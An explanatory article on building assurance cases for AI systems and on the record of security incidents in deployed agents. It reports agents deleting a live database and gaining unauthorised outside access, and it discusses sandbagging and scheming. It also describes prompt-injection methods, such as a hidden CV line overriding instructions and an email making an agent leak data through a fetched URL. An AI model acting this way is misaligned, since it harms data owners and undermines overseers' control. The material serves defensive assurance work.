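# Assurance Cases for AI Systems and the Record of Security Incidents in Deployed AI

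## What assurance cases and AI security incidents are

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety, but the same form can be used for security, reliability and other properties. British law first required such cases from the operators of nuclear plants, and since 2024 AI developers have begun to plan and prepare them for their models. Over roughly the same period, companies have deployed AI systems that run commands, answer email and move money, and some of those systems have destroyed data or given attackers a way in. An assurance case is in effect a prediction that such events will be rare or mild enough to accept. The record of security incidents is one of the few sources of evidence on whether these predictions hold.

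The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case more strictly, as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and made for a given context. "Sound" is used in the logical sense: the conclusion must follow from the premises, and the premises must all be true. Conforming to the standard doesn't guarantee either condition, because its rules cover the structure and vocabulary of a case but not the quality of its contents. The standard does list where doubt can enter, which is in the step from the supporting claims to the conclusion, the fit of the assumed context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. The owners of a case must also revise it whenever the system's design, surroundings or use changes.

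A company's sales staff might, for example, use an AI assistant to read and answer email. The main claim of its assurance case could be that the assistant will not pass customer data to outsiders. Narrower claims about, for example, which mailboxes it can open would support the main claim, along with test results and the reasoning that connects them. A checklist for the same assistant would record that the company had switched on encryption and logging, but would not explain why those measures are enough. A model card, which a developer publishes to describe a model, covers training, intended uses and test results for the model in general, but not for its use in this sales office.

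A benchmark score is narrower still. Suppose that malicious messages fool the assistant in 2% of trials. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Whether 2% is a good score depends on how many messages an attacker can send, what the assistant can access, and whether the benchmark's attacks resemble real ones, all of which an assurance case has to address.

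### Where safety cases came from

Accidents drove much of the history of safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries, describes how this happened in the nuclear industry. After the Windscale fire of 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and revised it in 1965, creating a licensing scheme that required nuclear operators to produce a safety case.

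The scheme shifted the job of explaining a plant's safety to its operator. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) contrasts two styles of British factory rule. Regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that employers securely fence every dangerous part of machinery, and left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Safety cases belong with goal-setting rules like the Factories Act. The operator, who knows the plant best, works out what could go wrong and how to control it, and an independent regulator with the power to stop the work challenges the result. This differs substantially from self-regulation because, after the regulator accepts the case, running the plant in any other way is an offence.

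The chemical industry was next. After an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a disaster at Seveso in Italy in 1976, British regulations required manufacturers to write safety reports from 1984. The offshore oil industry did not follow until after the Piper Alpha platform burned in July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was to require a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators submitted 215 cases, and Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that only one was late, by a day. Railways became subject to the requirement in 1994, during privatisation, and a 1996 revision of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard extended it to military equipment. Makers of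 cars and of medical devices such as infusion pumps became interested later.

These industries adopted safety cases without a trial showing that they work. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation built on safety cases is more effective than regulation without them, and they point out that aviation has an extremely low accident rate even though aircraft certification does not require a safety case. They also report complaints of a "tick-box" approach, and the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 severely criticised how the aircraft's safety case was produced. The main argument for safety cases is the plausible idea that reasoning is easier to challenge when it is written down.

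In August 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced a research programme on safety cases. It used the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case and noted that two developers already had something similar in their plans. Anthropic had sketched "affirmative cases" for a future tier of more capable models, and Google DeepMind had listed a safety case, tested by people whose job is to attack it, among its deployment measures. AISI started the programme because tests showing that a model lacked a dangerous ability, which were sufficient for the models of 2024, would not be sufficient for much more capable ones. It conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a full safety case for those models, so its researchers would begin with sketches.

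In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers mostly begin their assurance cases too late, with a finished model and a set of tests that it passes before release. In older industries, the case begins with the design and continues until decommissioning. Feakins et al. give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument that the engines are safe.

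### Agents and the parts around the model

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a program that lets a language model decide which tools to call and then act on the results. The mail assistant and a coding assistant that runs commands on a server are both agents.

GovTech's *What is a Baseline?*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, lists four typical components: the model, instructions, tools and memory. The instructions include a system prompt, which is standing text the developer supplies ahead of anything the user types. Tools are functions the model can call, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. Many need credentials, which are the passwords or keys that make other computers accept a request. Memory and other stored data carry over from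 one session to the next. A deployed product also fetches outside content as it works, such as incoming mail, web pages and attachments written by strangers.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an agent incident unfolds over a sequence of model outputs, tool calls and memory accesses, and that the conditions behind it may never have existed during testing. This is a problem for assurance cases that rely on test results, because those results cover only the combinations of conditions that the testers thought to set up.

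Prompt injection exploits the way all this text reaches the model. An outsider places text in material the model reads, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

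Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, a database weakness in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such boundary, since it only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises developers to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

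Security agencies therefore emphasize least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives examples of violations, such as a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. David C passes on a stricter version from an online discussion, under which a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this version, the mail assistant could not open the customer files while handling a stranger's message. That would stop many attacks, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing much of what the sales staff wanted it for.

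### Incidents, hazards and what makes them a matter of security

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes harm that happened from harm that could have. In its definitions, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

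- injury or other harm to the health of people
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", which includes near misses. Perset and Aranda make several clarifications that matter for security. Use includes misuse, intentional or not, so a thief's use of a chatbot can produce an AI incident. Financial loss counts as harm to property. Because the definition covers development, a system can cause an incident before its maker releases it.

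The OECD's wording does not mention an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues use an international security standard's definition of an attack, which is an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorised access to it or make unauthorised use of it. They distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders.

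That works for the doctored CV, but less well for an agent that misuses access somebody gave it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow that. If an honest administrator in a hurry made the same request, the agent would delete the same logs, but there would be no attacker. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Pustozerova and colleagues mention these events as caused by the AI and separate from the security incidents they study, though for the owner of a system that an agent entered, it was a break-in.

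Classifying incidents by what was harmed seems better. An event is a security incident if data, accounts or computers were destroyed, exposed, altered or entered without authority, whoever or whatever did it. Requiring an attacker would also exclude much of the record, since 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied involved no attacker.

Another, independent distinction is between realized harm, a consequence that a real party suffered, and a demonstrated attack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens with two events from the summer of 2025. A coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The deletion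 is realized harm. The Copilot event is a demonstrated attack because it worked on a shipped product and has no known victim. The paper separates an event's outcome from how the event came to light, since a criminal's attempt can fail and a researcher's test can hurt a bystander.

Definitions of "incident" vary, which changes how many are counted. Wang and colleagues count demonstrations on shipped products as agent incidents, while under the OECD's definitions a demonstration that harmed nobody is at most a hazard. The distinction between demonstrations and harmful events matters for assurance cases. One demonstrated attack is enough to refute a claim that no email can make the assistant leak data, but it has little bearing on a claim that leaks will be rare, which depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed.

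### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence about assurance cases and incidents, and much confusion comes from using one kind to answer a question that requires another.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of assurance | What would have to be true for the conclusion to follow? | Is it true of a given system? |
| Published assurance cases | What did a developer claim, and on what grounds? | Did the claim hold up in use? |
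| Case reports | What happened in one event, as far as the reporter could tell? | How common are such events? |
| Incident catalogues | Which kinds of failure have become public? | How often do deployed systems fail? |
| Controlled replications | Does the cause that a report names produce the harm in current models? | Was it the cause on the day? |
| Investigations with access to logs | What did the system do, step by step? | Would other systems do the same? |

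In replication, the least familiar of these methods, Wang and colleagues rebuild an incident offline along with a matched control, a copy of the setting that lacks only the suspected cause. They then run agents repeatedly in both. For the Replit deletion, the suspected cause was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. The software tests use the production database in the rebuilt incident and a temporary one in the control. If agents wipe the production data in the rebuilt incident but never in the control, the shared database is a cause of the harm for those models in that setting. Replication does not provide access to the company's own logs, which would show what the original agent did.

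## How an assurance case for an AI system is built

The builders of an assurance case start with an important claim and work down to facts that can be checked. They define the system, its use and its users, and state the top claim with a threshold. They look for hazards, split the claim into narrower ones, attach evidence and record their assumptions. Then they look for reasons the argument could be wrong and decide what would make them reopen it. In practice the order is looser, because a hazard found late can change the design or the claim.

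### Two notations for the argument

An argument with dozens of claims is hard to follow in prose, so engineers usually draw it as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a set of symbols for these diagrams. Its users agreed on a first standard in 2011, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group published version 3, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, in 2021. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence that about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014. The table lists GSN's six main elements, with examples from a case for the email assistant.

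| GSN element | What it holds | Example | Nearest equivalent in Claims-Arguments-Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, which is true or false | Staff approve few of the bad drafts they see | Claim |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Consider each step between a stranger's email and a leak | Argument |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Report of a trial with staff | Evidence |
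| Context | A definition or a description of the setting | List of folders that count as confidential | Wording of the claim |
| Assumption | A statement that the case leaves without support | Staff are as careful in busy months as in the trial | Side-claim without evidence |
| Justification | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Why the threshold counts leaks per year | Side-claim or note on the argument |

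Arrows labelled SupportedBy run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and arrows labelled InContextOf attach the context, assumptions and justifications. Adelard, which makes software for assurance cases, points out that an assumption can mark a question that another party has to settle. A company that rents its model from a developer will have several such assumptions.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer symbols. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses it because newcomers find it easier to read. The template relies mainly on two forms of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into claims about its parts, and needs a side-claim that the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to test. For example, "staff will notice bad drafts" might become "staff noticed bad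 drafts in a trial", with a side-claim that the trial resembled ordinary work.

Neither notation prevents a bad inference. *Annexe 5*, guidance on assurance cases from the British data protection regulator (ICO), uses the example of a claim that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that developers trained the system on deliberately difficult examples, and the evidence is a record that they did so. The record shows that the training took place, but whether it worked is a separate claim that needs its own test. The GSN standard calls this sort of gap a "leap of faith".

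### Fixing the system and finding its hazards

Suppose the email assistant serves sixty sales staff and runs on a model rented from an outside developer. It reads and answers mail and can search the company's internal files. Anyone with an email address, not just the staff, can send it text. The description of the system should also record the model version, system prompt, tools and folder permissions, because changing any of them can change what the assistant does. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without considering this context.

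The top claim could be that text from outsiders makes the assistant disclose a confidential file to an unauthorised person no more than once in ten years. Context entries would define "confidential" as carrying the company's label and "disclose" as sending out any part of a file. The threshold is set per year rather than per message because an attacker can keep sending messages. The claim also covers innocent text, since a customer who asks for "the latest contract" might receive someone else's.

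The limit of one leak in ten years is an invented figure, and choosing a real one means deciding how much harm to accept. Goemans and colleagues leave that decision to people who have weighed the system's benefits. Their own top claim is only that there is no "unacceptable" risk, because they think nobody can yet measure the risks of the most advanced models reliably enough to justify a number. With that wording, two reviewers can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. If the claim set a limit on leaked files, they could at least check whether the count exceeded it. Feakins and colleagues point to a British principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk keeps reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A company that followed it could not settle for one leak in ten years if an easy change would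 reduce the risk further.

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The assistant's main hazard is that a single program handles both strangers' text and confidential files. The team keeps a hazard log, which records the ways this could end in a disclosure and who is dealing with each:

- An email or attachment instructs the assistant to send a file.
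- An employee saves a hostile attachment to the file store, and the assistant reads it weeks later while working for somebody else.
- A customer's vague request matches the wrong file.
- The assistant opens a web address that has confidential text inside it, so that data leaves without any email.

It is easy to overlook that a web address can carry data out of a system. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an agent that only has to summarise an email but can also fetch web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the user's account number at the end. When the agent fetches that address, the attacker's server receives the number.

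Eliminating a hazard comes before reducing its risk. Sales staff don't need the payroll folder or the web to answer customers, so the company can remove the assistant's access to both. The safety of the payroll files then doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The risk left after all such measures is called the residual risk, and a named person has to accept it.

### Splitting the claim

Here, an outside message counts as dangerous if doing what it asks would disclose a confidential file. For such a message to cause a leak, the model has to draft a reply that discloses the file, an automatic monitor has to miss the draft, and an employee has to approve it. The argument is that each of these failures is unlikely and that a leak can't happen without all three.

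| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's resistance: the model drafts a disclosing reply to at most 2% of dangerous messages | Attacks by testers who know the defences and keep adapting | The company uses the version that the testers attacked | Outsiders find a kind of wording that no tester tried |
| Limits on sending: once the assistant has read outside text, nothing leaves without passing the monitor and an employee | Proof about the design, and a check of every tool's permissions | The code that enforces the limit matches the design | Data leaves through a tool that nobody listed |
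| Monitoring: the monitor stops at least 90% of disclosing drafts | Replays of recorded sessions with disclosures added | The logs show where each piece of text came from | A hostile request looks like a legitimate one |
| Human confirmation: staff approve at most 5% of the disclosing drafts that reach them | Trial with planted drafts during ordinary work | Staff are as careful in busy months as in the trial | Staff see so many drafts that they stop opening attachments |

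If 1,000 dangerous messages arrive each year, the expected number of leaks per year is at most

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1

which is one leak in ten years. The limit on sending doesn't appear in the multiplication, but the multiplication is only valid if no message can bypass the monitor and the employee. How much testing it would take to justify confidence in these figures is a separate and harder question.

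The evidence for the model's resistance is the weakest of the four. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures and defences, describes a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which injected instructions worked about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, a model long since superseded. Training models to give trusted instructions more weight and marking outside text as untrusted both lower such rates, but the review concludes that the studies show these measures reduce the risk only partly. Fixed tests also make defences look better than they are, because attackers adapt. Dongol cites experiments in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Testers who know the defences give a fairer estimate, though they still can't show that no attack works.

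The limit on sending can have stronger support, because it is ordinary code outside the model. Dongol studied agents that fix their plan of tool calls before reading any outside text, while a separate program allows or blocks each call. By the time the first outside text arrives, the program has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injected instruction could use. Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that, under these conditions, an attacker who sees the agent's outgoing messages learns nothing through injection that the planned task would not have revealed anyway. If the program instead withdraws the tools just after the assistant reads the email, an injected instruction can use them before they are withdrawn.

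The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call, and that when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets or on which calls the program blocks. It does not cover agents in which the model chooses every call. Many agents work this way, so the company might have to redesign the sales office's assistant to use the result. An assistant that loses the ability to send after reading an email also cannot answer it. The company could accept that for summaries and file searches, but replies need some other protection.

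Human confirmation can provide it if the employee approves the exact recipient and text, because then only that message can leave. In another of Dongol's examples, a user named Alice approves just the sending of one reply, and an injected instruction uses up her approval to send private data instead of her reply. Even when the approval covers the exact message, an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether the private data happened to match the approved text, but that is a much smaller leak.

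However, Dongol treats the reply that Alice approves as trustworthy. In the sales office, the assistant writes the draft, which a hostile email may have influenced, and a hurried employee may approve it with the wrong attachment. The proof guarantees only that the assistant sends what the employee approved, so finding out what employees approve requires a trial.

For the monitor, *ARGUS* (2026) proposes an auditor that traces each action with lasting effects back through its causes and accepts it only if the whole chain is legitimate. A draft with a contract attached would pass if the contract belonged to the customer who asked for it. The paper reports a better balance of security and usefulness than earlier defences. A stranger who convincingly poses as the customer could still create a chain that looks legitimate.

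### Searching for defeaters and deciding when to reopen the case

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. Version 3 of the GSN standard added symbols for such challenges. In a vocabulary that fortiss published for the notation, a defeater can challenge any element, including strategies and assumptions.

The most damaging defeater for the email assistant concerns the multiplication of rates. The calculation requires the rate at which staff approve drafts that the monitor has already missed. These are likely to be the most convincing drafts, because a message that reads like a routine request from a real customer may get past the model, the monitor and the employee alike. If just 1% of dangerous messages were that convincing, ten files would leak each year, a hundred times the threshold. Each of the four sub-claims might still have looked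 sound when tested separately.

The team can answer a defeater with evidence against it, or change the system so that the defeater no longer applies. Changing the system seems better for the convincing impostor. The assistant could refuse to send confidential files to any address that the company has not verified by telephone. If the team can do neither, it should leave the defeater in the case, where the person accepting the residual risk can see it.

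Some events should reopen the case automatically, such as a new model version, a new tool, wider folder access, a published attack on a similar defence or a confirmed leak. Results that differ from the figures in the case can also trigger a review. With 1,000 dangerous messages and the stated rates, the monitor should stop about 18 drafts a year. If it stops 40, either more dangerous messages are arriving than the team assumed or the model is resisting fewer of them. In either situation the case is out of date, even if nothing has leaked.

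Goemans and colleagues want a developer to attach two procedures to its case, one for revising it when circumstances change and one for taking the system offline quickly. They also record defeaters for their own proposal: harm may happen faster than people can notice it, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The sales office has a smaller incentive to keep its assistant running, because someone has to answer the mail while it is off.

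### What changes when the system is AI

Most of these steps would suit a railway signal. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the Australian research agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies to find out where AI needs something different. They sort the contents of a safety case by type. A claim may be absolute ("acceptably safe") or marginal ("no worse than the previous version"). It may hold only within stated limits, or it may depend on something the system cannot or will not do. The types can overlap. The arguments have six main forms, which the email assistant can illustrate:

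- Demonstrative: several layers of protection together meet the criteria, as with the monitor and the employee.
- Comparative: the assistant leaks no more often than staff did when they answered mail unaided.
- Risk-based: the estimated number of leaks is below the threshold.
- Causal: the team found out why an earlier version leaked and removed the cause.
- Capability-oriented: the assistant has no access to payroll files.
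- Normative: the company followed a recognised standard.

The evidence includes tests, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operating records and studies of a model's internal workings. Sorting arguments by form is useful mainly because different forms fail for different reasons. A comparison with staff is worthless if nobody knows how often staff leaked files, and following a standard proves little if the standard doesn't cover prompt injection. The paper classes arguments from a model's built-in refusals as deductive, which is doubtful. Deduction works when access to a folder is blocked, but testers infer that a model will refuse from a sample of prompts, and it may not refuse the next one.

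The review found that many studies compare an AI system with a baseline without showing that the baseline is safe. Many also do not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. At most a tenth connect their claims to monitoring after deployment. This last gap is serious because of how AI systems differ from the machines engineers developed safety cases for.

Developers train a language model to predict text and discover afterwards what it can do, whereas engineers can list most of an aircraft part's hazards in advance because they design it to a specification. The model's hazard log therefore starts incomplete, and the assurance case has to include a plan for finding more hazards. Lee and colleagues suggest a pattern that combines firm limits on access, an explanation and fix for each newly found hazard, and a new measurement of the risk after the fix.

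Many tasks also have no right answer to score the system against. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim is that a person and the model together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

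That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. The acceptance threshold was 5% inconsistency, so the model could have been considerably less consistent than the human baseline and still passed. Agreement is also a poor measure of safety, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. The paper's definition of risk includes security, but a reader could not tell from consistency figures alone whether a bidder could hide instructions in a bid, as in the doctored CV example.

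Finally, AI systems change often, sometimes without their owner's knowledge. If the developer of a rented model updates it, the sales office's test results describe a model the office no longer uses. Lee and colleagues propose comparing each version with its predecessor and tying live measurements to the claims. The case also has to keep the fixed threshold, because if each of ten updates is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before, the tenth may be far worse than the version people originally approved.

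### The BIG argument

The case for the email assistant leaves out whether it is fair to run the assistant at all. The company saves time, while its customers bear much of the harm if their contracts leak. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts this sort of question at the top of the case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the ethical, social and technical parts, and a grounded case keeps to established safety practice, such as starting from hazards in a known setting.

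The argument consists of linked modules drawn in GSN. The ethics module contains the argument that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. One of its claims is that no group bears only risk while others benefit. Beneath it, a system module contains the argument that the whole system is safe both inside and outside its intended operating conditions. Further modules cover the AI models, with separate forms for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

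An example from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the value of the links most clearly. Researchers trained a model to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden changes of dose can harm patients, and the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers retrained the model with information about the previous dose and a training penalty for sudden dose changes, and the rate fell to 8%. The clinical hazard led directly to a change in training, which would not have happened if the researchers had only tested a finished model for release. The new rate was still nearly three times that of the clinicians, and a full case would have to explain why that was acceptable.

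The sales office can't retrain a rented model, so it would use the general-purpose module. For each worrying capability, this module requires an argument either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with it or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues think that safety normally depends on the setting, but they accept that a few capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are a concern everywhere. Their examples come from separate projects, and they call for case studies of safety cases for actual AI systems. The BIG argument is so far a plan for how the parts should fit together, with little evidence about how well it works.

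### Arguing that a model cannot do the harm

Developers of general-purpose models have preferred a simpler argument. An inability argument holds that a model could not cause serious harm even without any safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one around a set of capability "red lines" that the model must not cross. The template by Goemans and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and AISI, develops the idea in detail for cyberattacks. Its central chain of claims runs roughly as follows:

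1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It cannot raise a person without technical skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
3. It scores below the apprentice's level on sets of practice problems that require the same skills.
4. It scored below that level in a particular test, and the testers got the best performance out of it that they could.

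The practice problems are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark, since the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The pass mark should come from experiments with real novices and apprentices. Testers then run the model as an agent, or give it to people and measure how much it helps them.

The template focuses on the easiest ways of causing harm. If a model can't help a novice with a simple attack, it is unlikely to help a skilled group with a hard one, so the developer can skip testing most of the harder cases.

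Goemans and colleagues list many defeaters. A developer eager to release a model has an incentive to choose test problems that the model does badly on. Testers may fail to find the prompts, tools or extra training that would bring out the model's full ability, and a government with a private collection of software flaws could train it better than they can. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main remedies are independent review, extra training on examples of success, and thresholds set well below the level of real danger.

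Practice problems can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on monitoring for those after release. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches the monitoring evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. Good monitoring supports a different claim, that the developer would notice a new kind of attack, and writing out the missing argument would have exposed the difference.

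### When the model can do the harm

An inability argument gets weaker well before it becomes false. As a model approaches the threshold, a slightly better prompt or tool may be enough for it to cross, so failing the test is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Once the model can manage the easiest attacks, the developer can no longer use them to rule out the harder ones, and has to examine each of those individually. A more capable model is also more likely to be able to sandbag. Eventually the claim is false, as it would be for the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that got into outside systems.

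The email assistant's assurance case could not use an inability argument, because a program that can find a file and send a message can leak the file. The case relies mostly on the claim that safeguards prevent a capable system from doing harm, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. The sub-claim about the model's own resistance is closer to a trustworthiness argument, which is the claim that the system would behave well even where it could do otherwise.

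Both arguments take more work to support than showing that a system failed a test. Lee and colleagues give an example of a control argument with three supporting claims: the system is restricted from using its dangerous abilities, nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). A developer making this case therefore has to argue that its own computers are secure, and the safeguards have to keep working for as long as the model is in use.

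Trustworthiness depends on predicting behaviour in situations that testers did not create. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a model's own aims. A training method called deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues treat the remainder as a risk that the developer has to accept. As with the 2% success rate for hostile emails, the figure alone does not show whether the risk is acceptable. Habli and colleagues add the option of having credible AI advisers oversee the model, but the developer would then need to argue that the advisers are credible.

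Developers who publish a model's weights have fewer of these options. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot take the copies offline. A control argument that depends on the developer's own safeguards is therefore of little use, so the developer has to show either that the model cannot do the harm or that its good behaviour would survive deliberate attempts to train it away.

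## How much confidence a case can justify

The figure of one leak in ten years in the email assistant's case comes from multiplying three failure rates. Testers can only estimate such rates from a limited number of trials, so the figure is only as reliable as those trials and the assumptions used to combine the rates.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers send the model 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% at p = 1%. If p were higher than 1%, the test would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The test therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 1%, a rate at which 10,000 attacks would still produce about 100 successes on average.

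The same formula gives the number of trials, all without a failure, that each claim in the assistant's case needs.

| Claim | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The model obeys at most 2% of dangerous messages | 149 |
| The monitor misses at most 10% of disclosing drafts | 29 |
| Staff approve at most 5% of the drafts that reach them | 59 |
| The whole system leaks at most once per 10,000 dangerous messages | about 30,000 |

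Testing the three parts takes 237 trials, while testing the whole system takes about 30,000. Nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that the team can multiply the rates.

How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose a model fails in 1% of 10,000 attacks, and a safeguard placed behind it would miss 5% of them on its own. If the two fail independently, 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 attacks succeed. But the 500 attacks that the safeguard would miss could include all 100 that got past the model, in which case all 100 succeed.

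The team can't easily measure this overlap, because if testers find no successful attacks on the model, they have none to try on the second safeguard. Testers can plant disclosing drafts, but these may be easier to spot than the drafts a successful attacker would produce. They could also attack a deliberately weakened model and run the successful attacks' output through the second safeguard, though a stronger model might fail in different ways.

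### Attackers who adapt

The 1% bound also depends on the 300 test attacks being a random sample of future attacks. Attackers look for whatever the testers missed, so this assumption is less reasonable here than it would be for metal fatigue, which doesn't depend on what the engineers tested.

Suppose one wording in a million defeats the model. A test of 300 random wordings would miss it 99.97% of the time, and the resulting 1% bound on the failure rate would be correct for random wordings. But an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it in every message, raising the success rate from one in a million to nearly 100%.

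Testers who adapt their attacks provide better evidence, but their 300 attempts are not 300 independent trials, since each attempt builds on the ones before. It seems more accurate to count one team's whole campaign as a single trial. If ten comparable teams each try and fail, the formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next such team succeeds. It gives no bound for a team with more time or better tools. The assistant's case can fairly include the claim that attackers with a stated level of skill, time and access failed. Estimating the number of leaks per year from that also requires a forecast of who will attack and how hard they will try.

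### Many claims, each slightly doubtful

Doubt also builds up across the claims in a case. Suppose a top claim depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and the team is 95% sure of each. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Whether or not they are independent, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 10 × 5% = 50%, so the probability that all ten are true is at least 50%. It could be as high as 95% if the same circumstances would make all ten false.

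A shared cause of failure weakens backup safeguards, but it can raise confidence that a set of claims are all true. To be 95% sure of all ten claims without assuming they are independent, the team has to be 99.5% sure of each. For the claim that at most 1% of attacks succeed, that takes about 530 test attacks with no successes, instead of the 300 needed for 95% confidence. The calculation only covers doubts about claims that somebody wrote down, so it leaves out a leak through a tool that nobody listed.

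### Methods for calculating confidence

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to do this kind of calculation for an entire argument. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five use Bayesian networks, in which an analyst assigns probabilities to the evidence and software calculates the probability of the top claim. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which scores belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. The last uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to check whether the results still made sense. For nine of the methods, they found inputs that produced implausible results. The other three had no worked example suitable for the test.

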